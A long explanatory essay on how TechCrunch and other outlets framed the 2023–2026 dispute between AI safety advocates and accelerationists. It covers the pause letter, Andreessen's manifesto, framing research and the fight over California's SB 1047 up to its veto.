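# TechCrunch's coverage of AI doom and accelerationism, 2023 to 2026

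## The publication, the two camps and the study of news framing

TechCrunch is an American news site that covers technology startups and their investors. Since 2023 it has reported on a dispute among its own readers. Some people warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and want precautions or laws to prevent it. Others want AI built as fast as possible and think the warnings do more harm than the technology. At the end of 2024 the site published an article by its reporter Maxwell Zeff headlined "Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024".

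The account below uses only the title, author and date of Zeff's article, whose text was not consulted, and compares the headline with independent reports of the same events. For other TechCrunch articles, it relies only on the headline and byline unless it describes their contents. Editors write the headlines at many publications, so "stifled" and "doom" may not be Zeff's words, and the article could well be more guarded than its title.

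### A site for founders and investors

Michael Arrington and Keith Teare, partners in the venture firm Archimedes Ventures, founded TechCrunch in 2005. Axios, in *Yahoo sells TechCrunch to investment firm Regent* (2025), called it one of the most influential tech news sites in Silicon Valley, with a focus on what matters to tech investors and startup entrepreneurs. The site had 12.6 million visits in February 2025, according to SimilarWeb figures cited by the technology outlet AIN (2025). AOL bought TechCrunch in 2010. It passed with AOL to Verizon, then in 2021 to the private equity firm Apollo, which ran it as part of Yahoo. In March 2025 Yahoo sold it to Regent, a media investment firm that had bought the publisher of PCWorld and Macworld the same week. Yahoo kept a small stake, as Chris Roush of Talking Biz News noted in *Yahoo sells TechCrunch for undisclosed amount* (2025).

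Advertising and events have paid for most of this. A former managing editor explained the economics in early 2024 in *TechCrunch+ Termination*, a newsletter from Lux Capital, the venture firm where the editor then worked. Founders of very young companies read TechCrunch, and the suppliers they pick early on can end up with contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Advertisers wanted to reach these founders before their competitors did, so a page view on TechCrunch could be worth five to ten times one on a culture site such as HuffPost. Articles about startups drew few readers, but they were the readers advertisers wanted. Articles about famous people drew the large audiences. A post on Elon Musk's latest remarks might take 15 minutes to write and bring in 100,000 views.

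The events business depends mainly on Disrupt, an annual conference with about 10,000 attendees. TechCrunch sold founders cheap passes and charged executives from older companies high prices for access to them. Sponsors supplied at least half of Disrupt's revenue, according to Digiday's *'Layer of data and efficiency'* (2020). A subscription product was meant to steady the income, but TechCrunch closed it in early 2024 and laid off eight people. According to TheWrap (2024), it set out to refocus its coverage on investors, founders and startups. But layoffs in December 2026 included two reporters who covered startups and venture capital, as Roush reported in *Davis among the TechCrunch layoffs* (2026) and *Reporter Temkin among the TechCrunch layoffs* (2026).

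The people with the most money at stake in the AI dispute are also TechCrunch's readers, sources and conference guests. Its reporters are likely to hear early when investors organise against a bill, and to know which investors matter. They may hear less from legislators' staff or from people an AI system has harmed. This closeness could make their judgements about who is winning in Silicon Valley more accurate, or it could lead them to overlook the dispute elsewhere. Yahoo owned the site when Zeff's verdict appeared and Regent bought it some months later, but neither fact shows that an owner altered its AI coverage.

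TechCrunch's one famous quarrel over money and coverage happened long before 2023. Arrington invested in startups before founding the site, stopped in 2009 after complaints about conflicts of interest, and started again in 2011. That September he announced CrunchFund, a $20 million venture fund that would invest in the sort of companies TechCrunch wrote about. The Los Angeles Times article *TechCrunch blogger Mike Arrington starts venture fund* (2011) lists Sequoia Capital, Greylock Partners and the founding partners of Andreessen Horowitz among the backers. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of that firm (usually written a16z), wrote the accelerationists' best-known manifesto in 2023. AOL put about $10 million into CrunchFund. It barred reporters at its media sites from investing in companies they covered but made an exception for Arrington, according to Xconomy's *TechCrunch and CrunchFund*.

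*This Week in Review* (Coddington, 2011) records that David Carr of the New York Times pointed to favourable TechCrunch pieces on companies in Arrington's portfolio and called the arrangement "almost comically over the line". TechCrunch's writers answered that the site had no editorial chain of command through which a founder could steer them. A columnist at Time largely believed them, arguing that posts that hurt Arrington's investments were easier to find than posts that helped them. One of the site's most prolific writers also said that most stories went live without an editor reading them. The columnist still thought CrunchFund created the appearance of a conflict of interest. Arrington left within weeks. The episode explains why people ask about TechCrunch's ties to investors, but it isn't evidence about articles other people wrote there twelve or thirteen years later.

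TechCrunch hired Zeff from Gizmodo in July 2024 as a senior writer on consumer news and artificial intelligence (Roush, *TechCrunch hires Zeff as a senior writer*, 2024). That summer, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. He had been at the site for about half a year when the verdict appeared. He left at the end of October 2025 (Roush, *Zeff departs TechCrunch for new opportunity*, 2025) and joined WIRED on 17 November to cover the business of AI. WIRED's executive editor praised his scoops on the startups and leaders behind the AI boom in a memo (reproduced in Roush, *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter*, 2025). Colleagues wrote TechCrunch's coverage in 2023 and since late 2025, so the phrase "TechCrunch's view" of the dispute lumps together several reporters who may not agree.

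### The camps

AI safety advocates want precautions or laws to guard against severe harm from advanced AI. Many of them worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a paper on how narratives about AI risk shape what governments do, describes people with this view as pushing for alignment research (technical work on making AI systems do what people intend) and global containment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that some want work on superintelligent AI to stop at once, while others mainly want the public to understand that time may be short. Heads of AI companies have also voiced concern, joining leading scientists in May 2023 in signing a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Opponents call safety advocates "doomers", which treats their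 view about probabilities as a matter of temperament.

The opposing camp takes its name from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that dates from 2022 and wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible with little regulation. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which is critical of the movement, describes its core belief as "the only ethical choice is to put the pedal to the metal", because the possible benefits far outweigh the risks. By this reasoning, delaying a cure or invention harms the people it would have saved. Accelerationists call those who want to slow down "decels", short for decelerationists. The camp also includes people outside e/acc, such as an investor who opposes a particular bill because it would burden startups but holds no accelerationist philosophy.

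A third group puts present harms first. Its members point to biased automated decisions, deepfake pornography, misinformation and the environmental damage caused by computing, and they regard talk of extinction as speculation that distracts from these problems. The journal Nature took their side in a 2023 editorial, which urged readers to stop discussing a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses large risks, quotes the editorial at length to dispute it. Some in this group also argue that stories of all-powerful AI benefit the companies that sell it. Members of the group often want regulation, as safety advocates do, but of different things and for different reasons.

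The third group complicates any two-sided account. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) makes this objection in its title, and nearly three years later NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) introduced its guide to the factions by denying that the battle was a clash between two opposing sides. Two camps are still a fair description of some fights, such as a vote on a single bill, but they leave out many people when used to describe opinion about AI in general.

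### Framing, and what researchers have measured

Framing is the choice of which actors, causes and stakes a news story emphasizes, and which words it uses for them. If a governor vetoes an AI bill, one reporter might lead with the startups the veto spares, another with the lobbyists who fought the bill, and a third with the scientists who supported it. All three stories can be accurate, but their readers will have different ideas of who acted and who was affected.

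In *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024) sorted the public discussion of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) into four narratives.

- The "existential risk" narrative holds that the next generations of these systems could escape human control, with consequences that in strong versions include extinction.
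- The "effective accelerationist" narrative holds that the benefits of rapid development far outweigh the risks, and that existential risk is zero or so near zero that one can dismiss it.
- The "real, immediate societal risks" narrative concerns itself only with tangible present harms and treats existential risk as a distraction from them.
- The "balanced risks" narrative accepts both classes of risk, looks for connections between them and wants policy to address them together.

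Zeff's headline pits the first of these against something close to the second. It leaves out the other two, although a California legislator could easily have voted for an AI bill because of either one.

Gilardi and colleagues also looked at tone. News articles about AI surged in 2023, and 46% of those on generative AI were negative, while positive coverage declined, according to *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from the Hertie School, one author's university. Negative coverage includes articles about deepfakes or lost jobs that never mention extinction, so the figure doesn't measure doom. By contrast, several studies described by Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, suggest that AI coverage is led by industry and generally positive, even uncritical. One of them, on British media in 2018, found that nearly 60% of articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement.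 Part of the difference is probably timing, since that study predates ChatGPT by four years. The two measures are also compatible, because a story can start from a company's announcement and still be gloomy about it.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. The researchers gathered articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 major English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They filtered 48,201 articles that mentioned AI down to 8,924 that were mainly about it, then added 4,000 of the rejected articles for comparison. They used two language models to summarise the moral of each story in a sentence and a few keywords. North American stories more often had morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, while stories from elsewhere put more emphasis on progress, prosperity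 and cooperation.

In the researchers' model, a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, against roughly 13 to 15% in the other regions. But a North American article on another subject had a 40.8% chance, so the region's news is negative in general, and somewhat less so about AI. Once Piper and Pearman adjusted for sentiment, North America's lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0, which leaves only a little extra caution about AI. The method has weaknesses, since the two models agreed only moderately on which keywords were most common and the articles stop in September 2024. The findings are also hard to apply to the dispute that TechCrunch covered, because greed, bias and exploitation are terms for present harms, and a press that warns of them has not necessarily been persuaded by safety advocates. The study covers a dozen major news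 organisations, and its results may not hold for a site that depends on startups.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether stories about extinction draw attention away from present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Each participant in a treatment group saw five headlines with their opening lines, all on either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. A control group saw none. The headlines were real ones, rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, also how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

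Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not reliably lower their concern about immediate harms. The second study gave some evidence of distraction, since participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not appear in the larger third study. Participants in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

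This is good evidence against the simple version of the distraction argument, in which frightened readers forget about biased software. Critics in the third group also fear that legislators and funders will spend their limited time and money on the wrong problem. That version matters more in politics but is harder to test with a survey, and showing people five headlines on a screen cannot establish whether it happens. The experiments also did not include a story about which side is winning, like the one under Zeff's headline. Readers of such a story learn that a movement is losing, which may affect how seriously they take its warnings, and Hoes and Gilardi did not measure that effect.

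## 2023: the manifesto, e/acc and TechCrunch's response

### The spring warnings

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter to AI laboratories. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't stop by themselves. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk. The signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A year later, in *The Pause Letter*, the institute's executive director, Aguirre (2024), reported that the letter had more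 than 30,000 signatures and that no company had paused.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war and proposes no policy. According to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the short text was meant to make this easier. People who might never have agreed on a pause could also sign it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, while Meta's leaders did not, as the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out.

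By June 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies had publicly endorsed the concern that accelerationists ridicule, and their companies kept building larger models. "Silicon Valley" is therefore an awkward name for one side of the dispute.

### Thermodynamics and markets

A Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos introduced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022, ten months before the pause letter came out. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that the reception was mixed and that several people asked what e/acc was. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

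Jezos and another pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, set out the theory in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how life began. On their reading, matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and turn it into entropy, and living things do this especially well. Evolution favours whatever replicates best, and intelligence helps organisms find resources. Jezos and Bayeslord treat companies and states as larger organisms that compete in the same way. They call capitalism a form of intelligence because markets move resources towards those that are useful to civilisation.

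Jezos and Bayeslord base their case against regulation partly on a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that regulation reduces variety and so slows adaptation, and that regulators work from models far too simple for the system they are trying to steer. They think the right course is to follow the "will of the universe" towards civilisations that capture ever more energy. They have "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and Jezos expects intelligence to move into other materials to reach the stars.

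Even if all the physics is right, it is hard to see how advice follows from it. A reader made this point in a comment on the post, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the universe has uses for the nutrients in the body. The appeal to Fisher doesn't address the catastrophe that safety advocates worry about, one that kills everyone. Variety helps a population adapt when some members fail and others survive to replace them, but such a catastrophe would leave no survivors. Jezos and Bayeslord do address a related fear, that unconscious machines might displace conscious beings. They predict that such machines would lose the evolutionary competition, but they offer no evidence.

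### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen brought accelerationism to a much larger audience and argued for it in economic terms. a16z published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. Andreessen told the podcaster Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

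In the essay, Andreessen describes the campaign for AI regulation as an alliance of "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The terms come from Prohibition, when religious reformers supported the ban on alcohol for moral reasons and smugglers profited from it. In his account, the AI Baptists sincerely fear catastrophe, while the Bootleggers want rules that shut out their competitors. He expects the Bootleggers to win, as he thinks the big banks did after the 2008 financial crisis. He counts paid AI safety researchers among the Bootleggers and calls the wider movement a cult.

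He then goes through five proposed risks and rejects four: extinction, damage to society from harmful output, mass unemployment and extreme inequality. He accepts the fifth, that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will misuse AI, but he thinks existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI can deal with it. He adds a sixth risk, China winning global dominance in AI, which he considers the greatest.

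Andreessen says the fear of extinction rests on a "category error". He argues that AI is code that people own and control, and that because it isn't alive, it has no goals, has no wish to kill anyone, and will no more come to life than a toaster will. But a capable system could be dangerous without being alive if it pursued an objective in ways its makers did not intend and could not stop. A chess program has no wants in Andreessen's sense, yet it can still capture a player's queen. The pause letter's complaint was that nobody could reliably control such systems. Andreessen has a better point when he asks what would falsify the prediction of catastrophe and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Safety advocates should have answered those questions, but their two short texts contained no answer.

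*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), posted on 16 October, widened the argument from AI to technology as a whole. Andreessen writes that growth has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, and that a society that stops growing turns to infighting and eventually collapses. He considers free markets the best way to develop technology because knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers, and no planner can collect it. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to society. He thinks that with enough intelligence and energy, prices would fall towards zero and the population could reach 50 billion or more.

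AI matters most to Andreessen because he thinks it could help with every other problem, including medicine. He writes that any slowing of AI will therefore lead to deaths, and he calls the deaths that the missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Near the end he lists enemies, which he says are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He describes a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". The list groups safety advocates with people who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

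The manifesto lists Jezos and Bayeslord among its "patron saints", and the e/acc label covers their views as well as Andreessen's, but they differ on whom technology should serve. Andreessen says the machinery of technology and markets "serves us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is, while Jezos and Bayeslord see no reason why humans should remain the ones it serves.

### If AI saves lives

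If Andreessen is right that AI will save a great many lives, delaying it would mean deaths that could have been prevented, and people who favour delay should count them. Calling those deaths murder is a much stronger claim. By the same standard, an investor who backed a cryptocurrency company when a medical one needed the money would also be a murderer.

The harm from a delay depends on what is delayed. The pause letter was about training the very largest models. It did not imply a ban on all AI research or on products already in use, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), so a hospital could have kept using its software. Aguirre later argued that narrower, controllable systems could deliver the benefits anyway, but the largest general models might turn out to be the ones that find the cures. The letter also called for a pause of "at least" six months and for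 confidence that the effects of powerful systems would be positive, so an accelerationist could reasonably suspect that the pause would never end.

The larger gap is on the other side of the ledger. A delay saves more lives than it costs if

*p* × *N* > *L* × *t*

where *p* is the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of extinction, *N* is the number of people alive, *L* is the number of lives AI would save each year and *t* is the length of the delay in years. Take an absurdly generous case in which AI would at once prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur in the world each year. A six-month pause would then cost 30 million lives. With eight billion people alive, it would still be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. If AI would save a million lives a year, a cut of one in 16,000 would be enough.

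None of this proves that a pause is a good idea, because nobody knows *p*. It could be zero if labs learn nothing useful during the pause, or negative if a less careful developer takes the lead, which is roughly Andreessen's worry about China. The dispute is about whether slowing down improves safety at all, and Andreessen doesn't discuss that in the manifesto. "Existential risk" appears there only as one of the names on the list of enemies.

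The market argument has a similar gap. Andreessen writes that an exchange between a willing buyer and a willing seller happens only if both gain, but a catastrophe would also harm people who took no part in the exchange. He uses Nordhaus's figure to count the benefits that spill over to outsiders, but he never counts the harms.

The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84% of the manifesto's roughly 108 statements. He thought many of the others were exaggerated, and he objected to accelerationism where AI's existential risk was concerned. That objection is consistent with agreeing with most of the manifesto, because most of its statements are about growth, markets and energy and don't imply a view on AI catastrophe.

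Meyer (2023), a Fortune writer, was harsher in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. He asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and raised the lives that AI might end. He granted that a few people see no good in generative AI at all, but accused Andreessen of attacking everything between the extremes. He thought risk management and tech ethics could help choose the route to the abundance Andreessen wants.

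Oldenburg and Papyshev make a related criticism of the whole genre in *The Stories We Govern By*, their 2025 analysis of manifesto-style texts from the rival camps, arguing that such visions of the future can narrow the options governments consider. Andreessen's manifesto fits this description because it presents a choice between acceleration and stagnation, with no obvious place for ordinary measures such as a safety test before release.

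### TechCrunch and two other outlets

TechCrunch responded within a day, on 17 October, with "When was the last time Marc Andreessen talked to a poor person?" by Amanda Silberling, Dominic-Madori Davis and Kyle Wiggers. The headline's objection is about class, since a billionaire is telling the world what technology does for the poor. Several passages in the manifesto are open to that objection. For example, Andreessen compares people who would live on a universal basic income to "zoo animals" farmed by a government, and he approvingly quotes Andy Warhol's remark that the president and "the bum on the corner" drink the same Coke.

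Of the four narratives that Gilardi and colleagues described, that headline is closest to the one about present harms. Nothing in it concerns extinction, and someone who thinks rogue AI is science fiction could agree with every word. It also mocks one of the best-known investors in the business by name, which counts against the crude version of the suspicion that a site dependent on founders and investors will flatter them. A single headline can't settle how a whole newsroom behaves, though.

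Alex Wilhelm's "Effective accelerationism, doomers, decels, and how to flaunt your AI priors" followed on 20 November, three days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, who was back in the job within the week. A prior is what a person believes before seeing new evidence, and "flaunt" suggests that people were showing theirs off. Some did, including Andreessen, who had put "e/acc" in his Twitter name.

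The headline is mildly rude about everybody, but its labels all come from the accelerationists, who use one for themselves and two as insults for other people. It leaves out safety advocates' own name for themselves. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* suggests that "decel" is a play on "incel". The labels also fit Altman badly, since he had signed the extinction statement in May while running one of the companies in the AI race.

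Fortune's headlines on 16 October led with the manifesto's own imagery. *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (2023) led with 50 billion people settling other planets. In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' says the myth of Frankenstein…*, Hagy (2023) used Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator, and promised to explain what Andreessen was "(probably) getting at". Meyer's criticism came the next day.

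404 Media, a technology news site, used the manifesto's most inflammatory line in its headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*. The headline is slightly sharper than the original, because Andreessen's sentence is about "any deceleration of AI" and doesn't mention regulation, but the reading is fair enough given his list of enemies. 404 Media finds most of the manifesto to be tame, familiar libertarianism, and objects that Andreessen is fighting a straw man, since hardly anyone opposes technology as such. It quotes Brian Merchant, who has written a history of the Luddites, on how the Luddites fought particular uses of machines that forced them into factories and drove down their wages.

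404 Media's main criticism is that the manifesto is self-interested, because venture capitalists gain the most if only markets may decide how society uses AI. Mother Jones noted that a16z had invested in dozens of AI companies. Self-interest doesn't refute the manifesto, but Andreessen has little ground to object to the criticism, because he told his own readers to discount anyone paid to worry about AI.

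Of these critics, only Meyer raised the possibility that AI might kill people on a large scale, and he gave it little more than a sentence. The rest of the case against Andreessen was about class, politics and money, and didn't depend on the arguments of AI safety advocates. The argument about money became more concrete in 2024, when a16z campaigned against California's SB 1047.

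## 2024: the California bill and the year-end verdict

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, according to his office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement the year before. The others were Encode Justice, which organises young people against harms from AI, and Economic Security California Action, whose director spoke mainly about the unchecked power of "Big Tech".

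The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to very large AI models. It covered a model if training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered a fine-tuned (further trained) version of such a model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation. When Wiener defended the bill in July, no publicly released model was large enough to be covered.

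The developer of a covered model had duties at each stage:

- Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that explained how it would test for dangers. It had to publish the protocol but could redact trade secrets.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
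- After release, it had to hire an independent auditor every year, send the state's attorney general an annual statement of compliance and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill defined a critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. The bill does not use the word "extinction", and only the part about models acting with little oversight resembles the rogue AI that safety advocates warned about. The parts about weapons and cyberattacks mostly concern people misusing AI, a risk that Andreessen had acknowledged in 2023.

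Only the attorney general could sue a developer for neglecting these duties. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also claim damages or ask a court for an injunction. Employees gained the right to report dangers to the state, and could go to court if their employer tried to silence or punish them.

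### The August amendments and the votes

The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Opposition grew over the summer, and on 15 August an Assembly committee approved amendments that Wiener had proposed in response. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, lists them.

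The amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator proposed in the earlier version, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties before any harm or imminent danger. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning from all duties.

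The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* records that Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that the limit on penalties significantly reduced the bill's protective power. But Anthropic (2024) pointed out in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred. The company now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain.

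Some of the largest technology companies and investors spent the summer fighting SB 1047, but the Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists members of both parties on each side. The Senate accepted the amended version the next day by 30 votes to 9.

### The opponents' case

Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups, organised an opposition letter in June that roughly 140 startups signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024). Meta told legislators in a letter that the bill would deter innovation, and Google predicted in another that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Both letters appear in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). a16z made the most detailed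 case in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, attacking the bill on seven grounds, from vague wording to damage to California's economy (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

a16z's leading concern was startups. It wrote that even early-stage companies routinely spend over $100 million on training, but its evidence was that many had *raised* such sums, which is different from spending them on one model. It also counted at least three existing models above the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That threshold was for fine-tuning a model already large enough to be covered. Meta had trained Llama 3.1, one of the three, from scratch, and it fell short of the 10²⁶ that the bill required in that case.

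The argument about open models was better. Meta and others publish some of their models for anyone to download and modify, and startups build on these models because they are cheap. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, wrote that the shutdown requirement would devastate the open-model community, since a developer cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, had already replied that the requirement covered only models under the developer's control. Brookings found the wording at the time ambiguous, and the August amendments made Wiener's reading explicit.

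Open models posed a harder problem, because a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading one in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, according to Brookings. A jury might therefore find it careless to publish a dangerous model at all, and a company that feared such a verdict might keep its models closed. Startups would then lose a free tool even though the bill didn't cover them. The bill's supporters could reply that nobody should publish a model that can be so cheaply altered to help build a weapon, and that negligence law could hold its developer liable even without the bill. Those replies are reasonable, but anyone who makes them accepts that there might be fewer open models.

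Li had a financial connection to the campaign because a16z had recently backed her startup. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, complained that Fortune published her article without mentioning the investment. Readers should have known about it, but the merit of the open-model argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Other eminent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Meta's Yann LeCun, also opposed the bill (Fortune, 2024). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are at least as eminent, supported it.

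Many opponents objected to the whole approach. In a joint letter published by the trade group NetChoice (2024), some acknowledged the amendments but complained that the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse". a16z added that the law already forbids bioweapons and large cyberattacks, much as Andreessen had argued in 2023. But such laws mainly threaten the attacker, who may not care, and don't require the company that trained the model to check beforehand whether it would help. a16z had a stronger point when it wrote that the industry had no standard way to measure AI safety. Anthropic also considered the science immature, but concluded that companies should write their own safety protocols and be held responsible for the results, which is roughly what the amended bill provided.

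OpenAI (2024) wanted Congress to act instead, because weapons are a matter of national security and state laws would form a patchwork. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He would have preferred a federal law too, but he and Anthropic both doubted that Congress would pass one.

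OpenAI could cite two powerful California Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and her district includes much of Silicon Valley. In a letter written after the bill was amended, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) praised the changes but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's construction.

a16z also warned that developers would leave the state. Wiener said this would not help them, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. a16z had read the text more carefully on this point. The final definition of a developer mentions no connection to California at all, so the courts would have had to decide how far the law reached.

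### Could founders go to jail?

Y Combinator made the campaign's most alarming claim, warning in its letter that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim had a basis in the bill, which until August required developers to certify their compliance "under penalty of perjury". The industry group Chamber of Progress noted in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that perjury can bring a sentence of up to four years.

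But under the California standard that Brookings quotes, a person commits perjury only by wilfully stating as true something they know to be false. A developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not meet that standard, so the claim was already wrong when Y Combinator made it. Most founders were also far below the $100 million threshold. Brookings listed the claim among the four most significant misrepresentations of the bill.

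In an interview on its website, a16z said more carefully that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the regulator could land a developer in jail. That was true only if the misrepresentation was deliberate, which a worried founder might have missed. In its August letter, a16z accepted that perjury has to be wilful, but argued that company officers would have to swear to risk estimates that nobody can make precisely, and might face charges for leaving out some remote disaster. Brookings also mentions a fear that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the clause. Perjury was probably a poor penalty for statements about uncertain risks, and Wiener gave up little by dropping it, since convictions are rare.

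The bill that the legislature passed does not contain the word "perjury". Calvin wrote that the amended version created no new criminal liability, so the jail claim had no basis in the bill that reached Newsom.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, objecting that the bill regulated models based on their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that did not cover them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill set strict standards for large models regardless of how people used them, even for basic functions that involved no sensitive data or critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

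Little of Newsom's reasoning is accelerationist. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. a16z feared that the bill would reach small companies, but Newsom objected that it did not cover small models. Taken literally, his objection implies that the law should cover more developers.

Wiener's concessions had made the bill more vulnerable to that objection. He had added the $100 million minimum to reassure startups, which prevented regulators from ever extending the law to a cheap but dangerous model. But Newsom's wish to regulate systems by their use was close to what the industry wanted. He opened his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation, but he didn't mention anyone who had lobbied him.

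### Three verdicts on the year

Maxwell Zeff's "Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024", catalogued under 1 January 2025, came three months after the veto of SB 1047. The headline doesn't name a bill and may refer to much else that happened that year, but SB 1047 is the obvious case for testing its claim.

Earlier headlines about the bill were more cautious about who had done what. In an August headline, The Markup described Silicon Valley as "trying" to kill it. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) attributed the veto to Newsom and the opposition to the industry. TechCrunch's headline presented the industry's attempt as successful and did not mention the governor.

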